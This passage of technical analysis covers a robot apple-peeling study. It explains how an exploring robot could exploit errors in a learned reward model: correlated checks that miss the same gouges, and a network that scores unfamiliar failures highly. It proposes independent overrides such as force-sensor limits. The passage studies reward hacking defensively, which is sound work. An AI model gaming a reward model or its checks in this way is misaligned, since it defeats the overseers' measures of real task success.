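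The thickness labels in the peeling study give little of this protection, because they come from the same expert as the overall score and one network predicts the combined reward. If two independent checks each miss 10% of gouges, only 1% of gouges get past both, but if the checks share a camera and fail on the same images, 10% do. A robot that explores can still learn to produce the gouges that get past both checks.

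The rule that an excessively thick segment earns nothing doesn't protect a practising robot either, because it applies only when a program calculates rewards from the expert's labels. The network is trained to predict those rewards and could still predict 0.9 for an unfamiliar gouge. CLIFT's zero score for visible failures has a similar gap, since a model has to detect the failure first. It would be safer to run the check separately and let it override the network, for example by setting the reward to zero whenever the force sensor reads above a limit.

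The weights determine how much reward the robot could gain by exploiting each kind of error. If separate models predicted the two parts of the apple reward, exploiting errors in the model for overall appearance could add at most 0.15 per step, while exploiting errors in the thickness model could add up to 0.85, or slightly more where this also lifts the reward over the threshold. A real gauge would therefore help most by measuring thickness, provided something else checked the length of the strip.
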